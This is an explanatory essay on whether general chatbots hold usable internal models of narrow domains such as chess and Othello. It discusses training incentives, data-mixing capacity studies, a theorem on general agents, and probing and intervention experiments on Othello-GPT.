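# Can a general chatbot hold a usable internal model of a narrow domain?

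## What is in dispute, and what would count as a usable internal model?

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it, then trained further to hold conversations. Its training text includes nearly every kind of writing, from records of chess games to recipes, court rulings and gossip. Researchers disagree about what a network can learn from this material. Some think it learns only what people are likely to write. Others think it also forms internal models of some of the subjects, such as a representation of a chess board that it updates with each move.

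The idea of an internal model is older than AI. As Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. AI researchers call this a world model. They often look for world models in board games, because they can compute the true position and the legal moves exactly and compare them with what the network contains.

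### How a chatbot comes about

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, using many layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all the tokens of the training text. This sum treats chess moves and the words of a novel in the same way, and it has no term for the state of the chessboard.

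After pretraining comes chat tuning, in which developers train the network further on sample conversations and on judgements of its answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. Many current chatbots also write out reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning becomes input for the tokens after it, so a chatbot that writes out the position after each move can read the board from its own text and need not carry it in its activations. This is a good way to play chess, but it means that legal play alone does not show whether the chatbot kept track of the board in its activations or in its written text.

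### The dispute in three steps

Sceptics argue that a network trained to predict all of discourse becomes a model of discourse, and chess is only one of the things people write about. In *LLMs aren't world models* (2025), the programmer Yossi Kreinin describes playing deliberately weak moves against a chatbot because he thought it had seen the good ones countless times. Around move 10, it moved a knight that was not there. When he repeated the experiment in August 2025, the chatbot lost track of the position by move 9. Kreinin's explanation is that knowing where the pieces stand would help predict moves and commentary "very marginally, if at all", so a language model learns about chess only by accident.

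In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Gary Marcus makes a related complaint about data structures. He argues that language models extract correlations between bits of language, and that nobody can point to where a model stores everything about a given person, such as Mr Thompson, or to the procedure that updates it. This is evidence against an explicit database, but much weaker evidence against a representation spread across thousands of activations, which is the kind the other side has in mind. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) draws on brain imaging and on models trained on child-sized amounts of text to argue that language alone will not build a thinking machine, and he counts world modelling among the capabilities outside language.

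*From Tokens to States* (2026) contains a formal version of the sceptical point, though its aim is to connect language models with world models. It defines a world model by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the next state (or the probabilities of several) for each state and action, and a distribution over starting states. Every language model meets this definition. Its state is the text so far, its action is the choice of a next token, and its transition rule is to append that token. But the world being modelled is a string of text. Recording a chess move adds a few characters to the string, but this description does not represent the move's effects on the board, such as a captured piece or a blocked diagonal.

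The objection is that the training objective does not settle what the trained network contains. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that calling these systems pattern-matchers describes how they were trained but not the system that training produced. If predicting chess records well requires a representation of the board, a network may form one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the more general claim that next-word prediction yields a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world behind the text. The usual example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on move sequences, in which *Emergent World Representations* reports an internal representation of the Othello board. *Does AI Understand the World*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes from that result that there is "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world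 models too. That is a long step, since Othello-GPT had only Othello moves to predict, while a model trained on human text has to predict much else.

Even if the step succeeds, sceptics reply that a chess model inside a chatbot would be a virtual sub-model, which would exist only as part of predicting what people write, and only when the text calls for it. Marcello (2022), in *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World*, wrote of outputs with no picture of the world behind them except one borrowed "through the patterns in the linguistic training corpus". Some researchers who look for internal models expect something similar. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a "local world model" as one that operates only on inputs from its own domain. They speculate that a general-purpose system may offer nothing more, but draw no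 sceptical conclusion from this. The two camps could therefore agree about what is inside the network and still disagree about whether it counts as a model.

### What a domain model is

A domain model has a set of states, a rule for updating the state when something happens, and predictions that follow from the state. In chess, the states are positions, the rule determines how each move changes a position, and the predictions include which replies are legal.

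The alternative is a table of surface regularities, such as which strings of moves tend to precede others. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates the difference with a network trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions in photographs. Malignant lesions in the training set more often had a ruler next to them, and the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. It did well on similar photographs but had learned nothing about lesions that would still help if the ruler were removed. Mitchell describes a world model, by contrast, as compressed and causal, and as something that can be run forward to make predictions.

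Mitchell also reports a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table contains only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. Predicting that requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. Working out how a heavier Sun would change the Earth's orbit requires a simulator that includes the forces. A domain model in the sense used here must at least predict how things change, as the orrery does, so a memorised book of chess openings doesn't qualify, however long it is, because it is a look-up table.

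The difference shows in a game that ChatGPT generated for Marcello in 2022. PGN, the standard text notation, lists the moves of a game in order, and this one begins:

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Bc5

Nine moves without a capture follow, in which both sides castle and bring out more pieces. The record then continues:

13. Bg3 Nh5 14. Qc2 f5

Each number introduces a White move and then Black's reply. A capital letter names the piece (N is a knight, B a bishop, Q the queen), and a move without one is a pawn move. Black's last move, f5, advances the pawn on f7 two squares. This is illegal. White's bishop has been on c4 since move 3, on the same diagonal as Black's king on g8, and only the f7 pawn stands between them, so moving it would expose the king to check. The move still looks plausible as text because Black has just moved the knight off f6, and advancing the pawn behind it is a common follow-up.

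If White's bishop instead goes to b5 at move 3 and the rest of the record stays the same, every later move remains playable and 14... f5 becomes legal. The two records are identical from Black's third move to White's fourteenth, so a system that relies on recent moves cannot distinguish them. One could add a rule to the table, such as "no f5 if Bc4 occurs earlier", but that rule fails as soon as the bishop retreats or another piece moves onto the diagonal. Each such rule needs further rules to cover its exceptions, and a system that updates a board needs none of them.

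FEN, the other common notation, describes a single position and omits how it came about. Just before Black's mistake it reads:

r2qr1k1/bpp2p2/p1np3p/4p1pn/2B1P1b1/2PP1NBP/PPQ2PP1/R3RNK1 b - - 3 14

The slashes separate the eight rows, starting from Black's side of the board. Capitals are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits give the number of empty squares. The bishop on c4 is the capital B in the fifth row. The rest of the string gives whose turn it is (b for Black), the remaining castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. Anyone who tests a chatbot has to choose between the two notations. The chatbot must work out the position from PGN but can read it directly from FEN, so playing legally from FEN doesn't show that it can keep track of a game.

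### Four tests of "usable"

A model can exist inside a network and be of no use to anybody. Four questions separate the ways in which that can happen.

How accurate is the model? To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations and tries to recover a fact such as which piece stands on c4. Li and colleagues give the idea a precise form. Let W be the world (here, the game), α the process that turns it into text, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the text into activations. A model M is present if some simple function g recovers it from the activations, so that

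g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W),

where φ is an equally intelligible function that takes the game to its board state. In practice the equality has to hold only approximately. The word "simple" does most of the work, because a powerful enough g could compute the board itself from a mere copy of the moves. For the same reason Li and colleagues require that no comparably simple function recover M from the input alone. A board found in the activations after a FEN prompt would be unimpressive on that score. Their definition covers the state and leaves out the updating rule, so it asks for less than a full domain model. It is stricter than a test of behaviour, however. A program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a stored table of move sequences makes no mistakes, and Li and colleagues do not count it as having a model of the game.

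The activations could encode the board accurately in a place the later layers don't use, so that it plays no part in the output. To test whether the model uses the board, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. The chess equivalent would be to remove the bishop from c4 in the activations, leave the text unchanged, and check whether f5 ranks higher among the predicted moves.

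Interventions and probes can both succeed on ordinary games without showing that a model is reliable in unfamiliar cases. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. With a consistent street map, it could have found detours. Kreinin's weak moves were an informal test of the same kind. They cannot show what went wrong inside the chatbot, because the same phantom knight would appear whether its internal board was missing, inaccurate or unused.

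The last test is whether a user can get at the internal model with an ordinary request. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recommends asking what questions a model should be able to answer, how hard it is to get the answers out, and how far the model would let a system adapt to novel situations. Chatbot users run into the second question. ChessBenchLLM, a public test that pits language models against chess engines and each other, includes two OpenAI models from the same family. In its mid-November 2026 table, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which works by continuing a text, got 99.6% of its moves legal at the first attempt, compared with 47.8% for gpt-3.5-turbo, the conversational version. A user who judged the family by its chatbot would therefore have badly underrated its chess ability. However, the two models were trained differently, so the gap does not prove that the conversational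 version has the same ability in a form users can't reach.

A system can pass any one of these tests and fail another, so the question "Does it have a world model?" has no useful yes-or-no answer until someone specifies the test.

### Ratings

Playing strength is usually given as an Elo rating. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

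with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. Take A at 1900 and B at 1500. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, ten to that power is 0.1, and E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a table, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to it. For a 400-point gap, the table in FIDE's 2023 regulations gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.92. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, in which the stronger side scored 88.2%, slightly below the figures from both the table and the formula.

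The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a rating has meaning only relative to the pool of players that produced it. The chess site Lichess uses a related system called Glicko-2, in which newcomers start at 1500, and Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns against comparing its ratings directly with those of other sites or federations. ChessBenchLLM ties its ratings to the Lichess scale. One of its reference engines, maia-1900, is rated 1816 on that scale and roughly 1560 on the FIDE scale, by a conversion based on survey data. The same table lists gpt-3.5-turbo at −500, below the 400 it gives a program that chooses moves at random. The −500 reflects the model's illegal moves as much as its skill, because a second illegal attempt at a move forfeits the game.

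Ratings also differ between benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 is rated 1334 in ChessBenchLLM and 758 in *LLM Chess* (2025), which ran it at a low reasoning setting and under its own rules. Ratings on engine lists are even harder to compare with these because they are based only on games between computers, according to ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which also runs engines as bots on Lichess, does not treat its list ratings and the bots' Lichess ratings as directly comparable. Subtracting a chatbot's Lichess-style rating from an engine's list rating therefore gives a number with no definite meaning.

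## Does training on all of discourse reward learning one narrow domain?

Kreinin's claim that tracking the pieces would barely help a network predict chess text is part of a general argument about incentives. In *LLMs aren't world models* he adds that nobody uses chatbots as chess engines, so developers have no reason to make up for the weak incentive. He accepts that networks learn some things about the world by accident, such as the concept of gender, which nobody teaches them. But he sees no theory or evidence that would justify relying on such accidents across a broad, defined set of circumstances.

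Kreinin also considers the reply that chess is an oversight developers could easily fix, so he turns to image editing. He asked a chatbot for the formula that combines a partly transparent layer with the one below it, and it replied that the normal blending mode uses no formula. A different prompt can produce a correct explanation, but he takes this as evidence that the chatbot has learned which words follow which questions. He applies the same reasoning to large code bases.

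The incentive to track a chess board depends on how much doing so helps to predict chess text, and on how much chess text counts in training as a whole.

### What the board is worth within chess text

An experiment by Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, bears on Kreinin's "very marginally". They trained small networks from scratch on chess games, in a notation that gives only each move's starting and ending squares. In some runs they inserted the type of the moving piece at random points in the training games, which made the pieces easier to track. They then tested all the networks on games without these hints.

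They measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the network predicts as well as if it had narrowed the next move down to eight equally likely candidates. The last column converts their results into bits saved per move.

| Training games | Perplexity without hints | Perplexity with hints | Bits saved per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 23.6 | 15.9 | 0.57 |
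| 50,000 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 0.16 |
| 200,000 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 0.06 |

With 15,000 games, the hints removed about an eighth of the loss, which is more than a marginal gain. With 200,000, they made little difference. A better explanation for this than Kreinin's is that the networks had learned from that many games to track the pieces accurately, so the hints were largely redundant. The table measures how much help with tracking reduces the loss, and it probably understates how much a network with no internal board would gain from having one.

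Simple arithmetic supports part of Kreinin's argument. If a network gives a share q of its probability to illegal moves, then learns to spread that share proportionally over the legal ones, its loss falls by −log₂(1 − q) bits per move. That is 1 bit when q is 50%, 0.15 bits at 10% and 0.014 bits at 1%. Training therefore strongly rewards a rough sense of the board but gives very little reward for eliminating the last errors, even though one illegal move can forfeit a game. This calculation covers only legality. Knowing the board also helps predict which legal move a player will choose, such as capturing an undefended queen, so its full value is greater.

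### A tiny share of the total loss

If w_d is the share of domain d in a chatbot's training tokens and L_d is the network's average loss on that domain, the total loss is

L = Σ w_d L_d.

Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to a chess game, that each move is one token, and that the network's loss on everything else is 3 bits per token. These figures are invented. With Toshniwal and colleagues' smallest training set, the loss on chess fell from 4.56 to 3.99 bits per move. The same improvement here would lower the overall loss from 3.0000156 to 3.0000099 bits per token. That is about two parts in a million, too little for anyone watching the overall loss to notice, even though the loss on chess would have dropped by an eighth.

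This doesn't settle the matter in Kreinin's favour, because training can make improvements even when they are small. It moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and each domain's contribution to that direction is weighted by the same w_d. If a parameter affects only chess text, chess alone determines where it ends up. The small weight makes chess's influence weak, but no other domain opposes it. If the parameter also affects recipes and court rulings, they will usually outweigh chess.

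If a network had enough capacity to do its best on every domain at once, its total loss would be lowest when each L_d was at its own minimum. Given unlimited data and perfect training, any share above zero would then be enough to reach that minimum. The weights matter because real networks have to trade lower loss on some domains for higher loss on others.

### How a game header changes the prediction

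The same idealisation explains how a general network could predict chess as well as a specialist in chess text, even though most of what it has learned concerns other things. The probability of the next token is a mixture over domains:

p(next | context) = Σ_d P(d | context) · p(next | context, d).

The first factor is the probability that the text belongs to domain d, given what has come so far. The second is the prediction for text in that domain. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, use a similar formula, with hidden concepts in place of domains. They prove that, given sufficient data, a sufficiently expressive network, proper optimisation and some further conditions, the network's activations are approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context.

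Suppose one text in 100,000 is a chess record. A PGN header, with lines for the event and the players, appears in half of all chess records but in only one in ten million other texts (all these numbers are illustrative too). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text with such a header is a chess record are

(0.00001 × 0.5) : (0.99999 × 0.0000001), or about 50 to 1.

The header has raised the weight of chess from 0.001% to 98%. Suppose the chess prediction gives the opening move e4 a probability of 0.45, and the prediction for all other texts gives it 0.0001. The mixture's probability for e4 then rises from about 0.0001 with the original weights to 0.44 with the new ones. The rarity of chess in the training data has almost no effect on the prediction once the header has appeared.

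If the records contain only legal games, an ideal chess predictor gives illegal moves zero probability, even in positions nobody has reached. It must behave as if it tracked the board, although the formula doesn't specify how. Real networks only approximate this ideal. They have no separate predictor for each domain, and they can weight the domains wrongly. For example, a conversation with jokes between the moves may look more like forum chatter than a tournament record, and people in forums often get the position wrong.

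### When a rare domain is worth the capacity

How far a real network falls short depends partly on what competes with the rare domain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. In the paper's shorter conference version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

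They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk biographies of 100 million other people, which the network rarely or never saw twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk cut the capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was lower by a factor of only 1.3 than after 100 exposures without junk. Junk that repeated the same few biographies did no harm. Adding a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. A PGN header marks chess records in a similar way, so it may help a network during training as well as in use.

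Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, replaced the junk with ordinary web text. They invented people with five attributes each, such as a birth date and an employer, and described them in varied sentences. They then trained networks of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of these biographies and web pages. To test whether a network knew a fact, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

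The results had sharp thresholds. A network with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, stayed near zero accuracy when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training tokens, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A network with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, was near zero at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At 20%, the smaller network was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

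Gu and colleagues compare the network to someone packing a knapsack. Each unit of capacity goes where it reduces the total loss most. Web text offers large returns at first and smaller ones later, while every biographical fact is worth the same as the next. The network therefore spends its capacity on web text until the return there falls to the level of the biographies, and if it runs out before then, it stores no biographies. In symbols, let r be the biographies' share of the data, p the frequency of each fact within them, and F(M) the lowest loss on web text that a network of capacity M can reach. The facts are worth storing only when

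r p / (1 − r) > −F′(M).

The right-hand side is the gain from one more unit of capacity spent on web text. It shrinks as M grows, so larger networks can learn rarer facts. If the web loss falls as a power of M with exponent α, the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues predicted from their web data that α+1 would be 1.283, and measured 1.152. At the measured value, a network ten times as large can learn facts about fourteen times as rare. They found a similar relation in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families of language models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency.

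In one study, 1,000 exposures nearly repaired the damage, while 3,000 achieved nothing in the other, probably because the competing text was different. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks could learn almost nothing from junk that rarely recurred, so they had capacity left for the useful facts. There is always more to learn from web text, and it permanently occupies a small network's capacity.

Chess should have an advantage over a collection of biographies, because one procedure for updating the board serves every move of every game, whereas each birth date is a separate fact. The procedure may therefore take up little capacity relative to how often it is used. But learning a procedure can still involve a threshold. When Gu and colleagues planted worked examples of calculating the slope between two points in a collection of mathematical web pages, they found similar jumps. They add that a mixed collection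 of real texts may show no single jump, because its contents differ in difficulty and frequency.

Three papers from 2026 develop this picture. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, also treat training as the division of a limited capacity M among domains, but they assume that the loss on each domain falls as a power of the capacity m_d it receives:

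minimise Σ w_d (C_d + A_d / m_d^a), subject to Σ m_d ≤ M.

The exponents may differ slightly between domains, but if they all equal a, the solution gives each domain capacity in proportion to (w_d A_d)^(1/(a+1)). If all domains are also equally hard and a is 0.283, the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured for web text, a domain with one part in 100,000 of the data receives about one part in 8,000 of the capacity. Rare domains get more than their share of the data, and there is no threshold below which a domain gets nothing, because the first units of capacity greatly reduce the loss in every domain. Whether chess faces a threshold depends on the shape of its loss curve, which these experiments did not measure. They do show that capacity is not divided in fixed proportions. Moving from a small network to a large one reduced the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as moving from a small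 network to a medium one, while the ratio for general knowledge was 4.3.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) attributes the threshold to the speed of learning. On this account, the speed depends on how concentrated the material is at each step of training, and below a critical concentration learning is too slow for any realistic amount of training to suffice. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If capacity is the obstacle, a larger network will help, as it did in Gu and colleagues' experiments. If concentration is the obstacle, presenting the chess games together in one stage of training should also help. Both explanations could be true, and neither supports the idea that a model will eventually learn chess from enough games scattered through its training data.

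### Does breadth help?

Other domains compete with chess for a network's capacity, but they can also teach skills that chess text needs. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) assume that domains share their most common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, and differ in the rare ones. They build on a simpler model in which a network learns skills in order of frequency until its capacity runs out. Applied to chess, this would mean that the network needs little extra capacity for move numbering and the alternation of players, because it learns them from other text, while the geometry of the board has to compete with the special skills of every other domain. Their theory predicts the losses of real networks better than earlier formulas do, which makes the assumption useful for choosing training data but doesn't show that networks store skills in this way.

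In a more direct test, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games, both from scratch and from versions already trained on language. With 200,000 computer-generated games, all seven made more illegal moves if they had been trained on language first. Flan-T5's error rate was 45.0% with language training and 21.2% without it, while Mistral's was 18.2% with it and 17.7% without. With the full set of several million games, every version's error rate fell below 0.1%. Language training seems to have hindered learning from the smaller set but no longer mattered with the full one. However, the experiment trained on the two kinds of data one after the other, and it reduced Othello to a vocabulary of 60 squares, without the commentary and instruction that could connect the game to the rest of language.

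### A theorem about general agents

The strongest theoretical argument for internal models infers them from what a system can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent which reliably achieves many multi-step goals in an environment must have learned a predictive model of that environment. The model consists of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It therefore includes the rule for updating the state, which a probe for the board state alone would miss.

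The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent observes the state fully and chooses its actions deterministically, given a goal.
- For every goal of up to n successive steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

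The proof extracts the model by offering the agent a choice. Suppose one wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. The agent receives a goal with two alternatives: repeat the action n times and obtain s′ at most k times, or repeat it n times and obtain s′ more than k times. It must commit to one alternative with its first move. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so its choice reveals on which side of k it expects the result to fall. Repeating the question with different values of k locates the point at which the choice switches, and that point divided by n is an estimate of the probability. The error is at most

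√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of one half and a failure rate δ of 10%, the error bound is about 0.105 when n = 51 and about 0.053 when n = 201. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

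Chatbots fit some of the theorem's assumptions better than others. They usually choose tokens with some randomness, and a player who sees only a list of moves does not see the board directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, though δ must be below one half for random choices. Chess poses another difficulty because a captured piece never returns, so most positions cannot be reached from most others. Counting the start of a new game as an action solves this.

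The competence assumption is the serious obstacle, because a chatbot can cover many subjects without meeting it. "General" here means able to achieve many goals within one environment. Drafting contracts and explaining recipes well is no evidence that a chatbot can achieve goals on a chessboard, and a chatbot that loses track of the pieces by move 9 plainly fails the condition there. Treating the whole world as the environment doesn't remove the obstacle, because chess goals would then be among those the chatbot has to achieve.

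Pretraining doesn't require this kind of competence either, since it scores one token at a time. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, even if the agent is perfect. Next-token predictors may still have a model, because a network that predicts chess records may need to represent the board to forecast moves. But the second theorem does mean that the first cannot supply the general guarantee that Kreinin says is missing. The first theorem assumes competence and leaves open whether training on all of discourse will produce it.

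If a chatbot can reach a wide range of multi-step goals in chess, the theorem implies that its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the rules. Richens and colleagues point out that this does not imply the chatbot uses the rules to plan. Its model of chess may also depend on a board written out in its reasoning.

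## Does a network trained only on game records form a model of the game?

The most direct way to find out what next-token prediction can teach a network about a game is to train it only on records of that game. None of the network's capacity then goes to other subjects, and anything it learns about the board must come from the records. Since 2021, researchers have run this kind of experiment on chess, Othello, Sudoku and poker.

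### Testing a chess network with prompts

Toshniwal and colleagues tested their chess networks, which had 12 layers, without looking inside them. Since their notation gives the starting square before the ending square, a tester can supply a game and the starting square of the next move, then see which ending square gets the highest probability. One of their examples begins:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1

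White's bishop on f1 can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicted g1, that would suggest it doesn't correctly represent what kind of piece is on f1, since bishops can't move sideways. Predicting g2 would suggest it doesn't represent the white pawn there.

This test used 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game that the networks had not seen. The top prediction was legal in 74.0% of cases after training on 15,000 games, 92.9% after 50,000 and 97.7% after 200,000. The 97.7% fell to 91.9% when the prompt named a movable piece other than the one the player moved. Players move pieces for a reason, so a prompt that names a piece with no sensible move is unlike the games the network learned from.

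The networks trained with occasional piece names could be tested more directly on whether they tracked where pieces were. In this test, the prompt ends with a letter such as N, and the network has to name a square with a knight on it. After training on 200,000 games, the network named a correct square at least 99.6% of the time. It predicted a legal ending square in 97.0% of cases for the piece actually moved and 93.1% for other pieces. Most of its errors were therefore about where a piece could go, which depends on whether other pieces block its path and whether the move would leave the player's own king in check.

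These results make it likely that the networks represent the board internally, but they are based only on the networks' output, which a large enough table of move sequences could in principle reproduce.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, first published in 2022, Kenneth Li of Harvard and five colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than chess's, although it still has too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

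A record of the game lists only the squares played, not the colours of the discs. In the study's layout, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Suppose the record begins F4, D3. Black's disc on F4 turns E4 black, and White's disc on D3 turns D4 white. Neither change appears in the record, so a network has to work out the effects of the moves to determine the colour of D4.

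The researchers trained an 8-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives its size as 25 million parameters. The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on about 110,000 tournament games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network on random games, excluding every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

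They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. For each answer, a linear probe multiplies each of the 512 activations in a layer by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. The best linear probe got 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, which has a small layer of its own between the activations and the answer, got only 1.7% wrong.

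Training evidently added something to the activations that made the board much easier to recover. The non-linear probe got at least 25.4% of the squares wrong on an untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves. If the probe had computed the board from traces of the moves, it should have done well there too.

### Why a probe is not enough

Even with this check, the later layers might not use the board the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between a probe and the network it examines a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends treating probe results as hypotheses that other methods, such as interventions, must confirm. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a powerful probe can even do well by exploiting noise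 when the activations lack the information.

Kenneth Li's team tested their hypothesis by editing the network's internal board. They gave the network a partial game, chose a new state for one square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched that state. The later layers partly restored the original board, so the team repeated the adjustment in each of them. They left the list of moves unchanged and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

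For example, after F4 and D3, Black can legally play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If D4 were black instead of white, C3 and C4 would be illegal, while D2 and D6 would become legal. A network unaffected by the edit would still predict the original five moves. That would count as four errors, two for including illegal moves and two for omitting legal ones.

Over 1,000 edits of this kind, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors. The original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors if scored against the edited boards. A second set of 1,000 tests used only boards that no legal game can reach. The edited D4 position is such a board, because each side always has exactly three discs after the second move. On the impossible boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

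This intervention is much stronger evidence than the probe alone. The researchers adjusted the activations to change the probe's output, without targeting particular move predictions, and the predictions changed as the rules of Othello require. Because no sequence of moves leads to the impossible boards, they make it harder to argue that the probe had merely translated a memory of the moves into a board.

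The team also used interventions to find which squares affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were nearly always the squares that made the predicted move legal. In the network trained on tournament games, many other squares also affected the prediction, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

### "Black" and "white", or "mine" and "yours"

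Kenneth Li's team concluded from the failure of the linear probes that the network stored the board in an essentially non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes failed because they labelled discs as black or white, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Since the network predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for both, it can use a single procedure if it treats discs as "mine" and "yours".

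To see why this defeats a linear probe for colour, suppose the network stores a number m for the disc on D4, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. It also stores a number t, which is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. There are four cases:

| Player to move | Disc on D4 | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | white | −1 | +1 |
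| White | black | −1 | −1 |
| White | white | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "black" computes a score am + bt + c, where a, b and c are fixed numbers. The score must be positive in both rows with a black disc. Those two scores, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The score must be negative in both rows with a white disc, but those two scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c can satisfy both requirements.

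A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black or white. A non-linear probe can learn to compute the colour by multiplying these two values, while a linear probe for "mine" needs only the first. In the tests by Nanda and colleagues, the best linear probe for black, white and empty squares was 75.0% accurate, and the best non-linear probe was 98.7% accurate. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6%.

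*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives the same explanation for the labels, that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are one's own. It also found that a linear probe could recover the board from a single-layer Othello network.

The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations in each layer:

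x′ = x + αp

Here x stands for the activations, p for the probe's direction for a statement such as "D4 is mine", and α for the strength of the edit. Flipping discs with this edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the older method's 0.12. Using it to erase discs reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. A single addition is also less likely to produce artefacts than repeated optimisation. The result is relevant to Marcus's complaint that nobody can point to where a language model stores a fact, because researchers can identify the direction in Othello-GPT that records who owns D4, although it is spread across 512 activations.

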